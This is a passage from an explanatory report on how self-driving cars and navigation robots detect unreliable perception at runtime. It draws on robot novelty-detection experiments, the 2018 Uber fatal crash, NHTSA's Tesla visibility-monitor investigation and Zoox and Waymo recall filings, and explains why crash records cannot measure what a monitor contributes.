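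Training with faults produced the largest improvement, raising the completion rate in the mixed test from 0% to 58% without any auxiliary signal. But it also made the agent drive more slowly, even when perception was correct. An uncertainty estimate is supposed to prevent this by limiting caution to when it is needed. The agent given the estimate was less cautious, but it completed fewer runs.

### Robots that back away from the unfamiliar

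Tests with real robots began earlier, with Richter and Roy's *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017). According to *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025), the method uses an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar images and then switches the robot to a default behaviour. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) classes it as a "naive" detector, which recognises an image as new only if its structure differs from that of the training images. The robot could therefore miss an unfamiliar object with a familiar structure and fail to become more cautious.

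A fixed default behaviour is also the same whatever caused the alarm. *SCALE* (2024) lets the robot choose its way back to familiar surroundings. One network learns to imitate the outputs of another, whose random weights never change. The imitation is worse on inputs unlike those in training, so the difference between the two outputs measures novelty. The robot predicts this difference for several possible paths and takes the path where it is smallest. In examples from three outdoor environments, the robot corrected its course this way and reached its goal without human help.

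Wang and colleagues use the position of the unfamiliar area in the image to decide how the robot should move. Their robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, learned to follow paths from 30 hours of recordings in which a person steered a robot. Like a variational autoencoder, its network turns each image into a distribution over codes, which training keeps close to a standard normal distribution. A large deviation from the standard normal indicates an unfamiliar image. The system then finds the parts of the image that contributed most to the deviation. If they are on one side, the robot turns toward the other. If they are in the middle, it retraces its last movements. After several unsuccessful attempts, it asks for help.

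The team staged each type of failure 20 times and compared this robot with one that received the same alarms but chose its response at random.

| Failure | Alarm raised | Handled, response uses position | Handled, random response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | 18 of 20 | 17 | 11 |
| Blocked path with a way round | 20 of 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Dead end | 20 of 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Blacked-out camera image | 20 of 20 | 20 | 20 |

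The right response to a dead end or a blacked-out image was to ask for help. Using the position of the unfamiliar area made no difference with a black image, where every part is equally uninformative. It helped most with moving obstacles, where a wrong turn leaves little time for a second attempt. Of the 18 moving obstacles that triggered an alarm, the robot handled 17 when it used the position and 11 when it did not. The numbers are small, but using the position helped with all three kinds of failure that had a visible cause.

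The position can also mislead the robot. In some blocked paths, false highlights in the image guided it back towards the obstruction. A second navigation network with coarser image features also raised an alarm for 18 of 20 moving obstacles, but handled only 14.

The additional training had little effect on normal driving. When no failures were staged, the robot completed 90% of runs on one task both before and after the training, while its completion rate on another task fell from 90% to 80%. On a 300-metre route through a building and a park, it recovered from three failures without human help.

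The staged trials show that the same alarm is more useful when the robot can locate the problem, but they don't show how many collisions the alarms prevented, because there was no comparison robot that ignored them. An alarm's usefulness also depends on how the vehicle can respond. A walking robot can back up or turn on the spot within a couple of seconds, but a car in traffic usually can't do either.

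## What do incidents on public roads show?

Investigators' reports on road incidents and companies' recall filings describe how commercial systems behaved in traffic when perception was unreliable. In some cases the system did not detect the problem, and in others it had signs of trouble but used them poorly. Investigators can't rerun an incident with and without a monitor, as experimenters can with a simulated drive.

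### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

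| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
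| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It also assumed that objects labelled "other" were stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Uncertainty about the label therefore made the car less cautious. A planner following PURSS would have allowed for every plausible label. If the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, they would have shown her moving towards the car's lane, whatever her label.

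The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But the changing labels were a sign of doubt, and the software could have counted the changes without an uncertainty estimate from a neural network. The traffic-sign wrapper by Groß and colleagues uses such a count as one of its inputs. We can't tell from a single crash how many false alarms a count would have caused in Tempe, because that depends on how often labels also changed harmlessly.

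When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. It was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

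The late recognition mattered more than the delay. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Under these limits, a car at 44 mph has to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. The lidar had first detected the woman three seconds before that point. If the car had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

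Two other safeguards failed. The human operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

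After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It also removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't show whether false alarms would increase at higher speeds.

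### Tesla's monitor for impaired cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to perceive the road and depends on the driver to take over when it fails. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which monitors at runtime for conditions that impair the cameras.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined this monitor in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected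 it.

Glare and fog affect large parts of the image, so a monitor can in principle detect them without knowing which objects the network has missed. It is hard to do this without constant false alarms, and the simple image check in the runway study by Dario and colleagues failed to avoid them in heavy fog. Tesla may face a similar trade-off. In the letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks the company about any changes since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause.

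A correct alarm doesn't help if the driver doesn't notice it. According to the letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers. The agency notes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they had to intervene.

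Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. It probably would not have changed the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

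### Smoke, floods and closed lanes

A driverless taxi has no driver to alert, so it must handle uncertainty itself or ask remote staff for help. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles in July 2026 because they might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), describes an empty car that drove into the scene of a fire on 20 June. Smoke hid the scene, and no cones closed it off. The car braked hard and tried to steer away before it stopped, then reversed with help from a remote worker.

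Zoox says its remedy improves an "existing capability" for detecting smoke, so the car already had some means of recognising the hazard. The hard braking suggests that the car detected something late, which could have been the smoke or an obstacle behind it. Zoox first kept its cars away from active fires and then released new software on 15 July. The company found no other event of this kind.

Stopping can itself cause harm at an emergency scene. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top US vehicle safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders.

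On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Slowing down is sensible if it gives the car time to estimate the water's depth, but the car must stop if the depth is still uncertain when it gets there. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when those roads were likely to flood.

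The evidence on construction zones is less clear. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says those seven entries happened because the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, so they may be perception errors, planning errors or both.

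Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one, so the car can act on an uncertain detection without stopping completely. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the last three came days after another software update, and quotes an official description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

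California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Rivers explains that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo had tried to make its cars handle doubtful lanes better, but it then removed those lanes from the cars' operational design domain.

### When many cars are in doubt at once

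During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars reportedly asked remote staff to confirm how to proceed. Each request may have been reasonable, but there were more than the staff could handle, so they piled up.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 800 cars share a remote team that can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute. In a power cut, each moving car meets a dark traffic light every two minutes and asks for help at one in five of them. The fleet at first sends 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the team can answer. Cars stand still while they wait and send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once 400 cars, half the fleet, are waiting. Each car then waits ten minutes for an answer.

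If the cars requested help at only one dark light in 20, the team could keep up. The alarm rate on a normal day would not reveal this problem, which depends on how many cars raise an alarm at the same time. Stops also do more harm when hundreds of cars make them at once, since they can block junctions and emergency vehicles. Engineers therefore need to test the threshold for requesting help against events that affect a whole city. Information from outside the car could also help. For example, a report of a power outage would explain a dark traffic light.

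Errors can also affect many cars at once. Of the 13 entries into construction zones in Waymo's filing, five happened on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same road closure, and if the monitor misses the problem in one car, it will probably miss it in the next.

### What developers disclose about their monitors

US recall forms have a field for the cause of a defect and another for any warning that can occur. Both are blank in the three 2026 filings on smoke, flooding and construction zones. The filings describe what the vehicle did and what the company changed, but they give no alarm rate, threshold or estimate of crashes avoided, so they don't show how reliable the company's monitors are.

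In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox explains that a stationary or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off. Zoox adds that a separate system detects impacts and notifies remote staff. This system provides an independent check, but it can respond only after a collision.

NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a useful guide to what is missing. For two versions of the visibility monitor, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA requests:

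- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases
- the alarm threshold, with the reasons for any changes
- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust

The letter also requests the time between an obstruction coming into view and the system recognising it, and the time between recognition and the driver receiving an alert. An engineer could use these figures to work out how often alarms are right and whether they leave the driver enough time to react. The letter sets a deadline of 12 August 2026 and allows Tesla to request confidentiality for parts of its answer.

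Public statements about these systems can be much less cautious. The letter lists a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which would mean the car does not need a monitor for poor visibility.

### Why incident records can't measure the gain

A crash record includes only the cases in which the safeguards failed. Suppose one fleet has 100 dangerous perception failures a year, and its monitor prevents 90 of them from ending in a crash. Another fleet has ten such failures, and its monitor prevents none. Both fleets record ten crashes in which the monitor failed, so an investigator with only the crash reports could not tell which monitor works better.

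The Tesla investigation has the same problem. Its nine crashes show that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare or dust, but not how often it works. Even the number of crashes is uncertain, because Tesla could not consistently identify such crashes from its internal data. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Harm from unnecessary alarms is just as hard to find in the records. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles hit Uber's automated test cars from behind 25 times, according to the NTSB. That count alone doesn't show whether any of these crashes followed an unnecessary stop.

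Comparing incidents before and after a software update doesn't solve the problem either. Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times between 11 April and 18 May, and entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November. Judging whether the June update helped requires knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period and how many closures they met. Waymo's failures to stop for school buses raise a similar question. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents came after the software fix. This is a reason to doubt the fix, but more driving or closer attention to the problem could also have contributed.

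A low crash rate for the whole vehicle doesn't show what its monitor contributes. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, the difference could come from better sensors, constant attention, cautious driving or the choice of roads.

To isolate the monitor's effect, a company could randomly assign two versions of it to otherwise identical cars. If cars with the old version have one relevant crash per million kilometres and the new version halves that rate, each group would need to drive about 47 million kilometres for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Near misses and hard braking are more frequent, so counting them would produce a result sooner, but the company would have to show that fewer of them also means fewer crashes.
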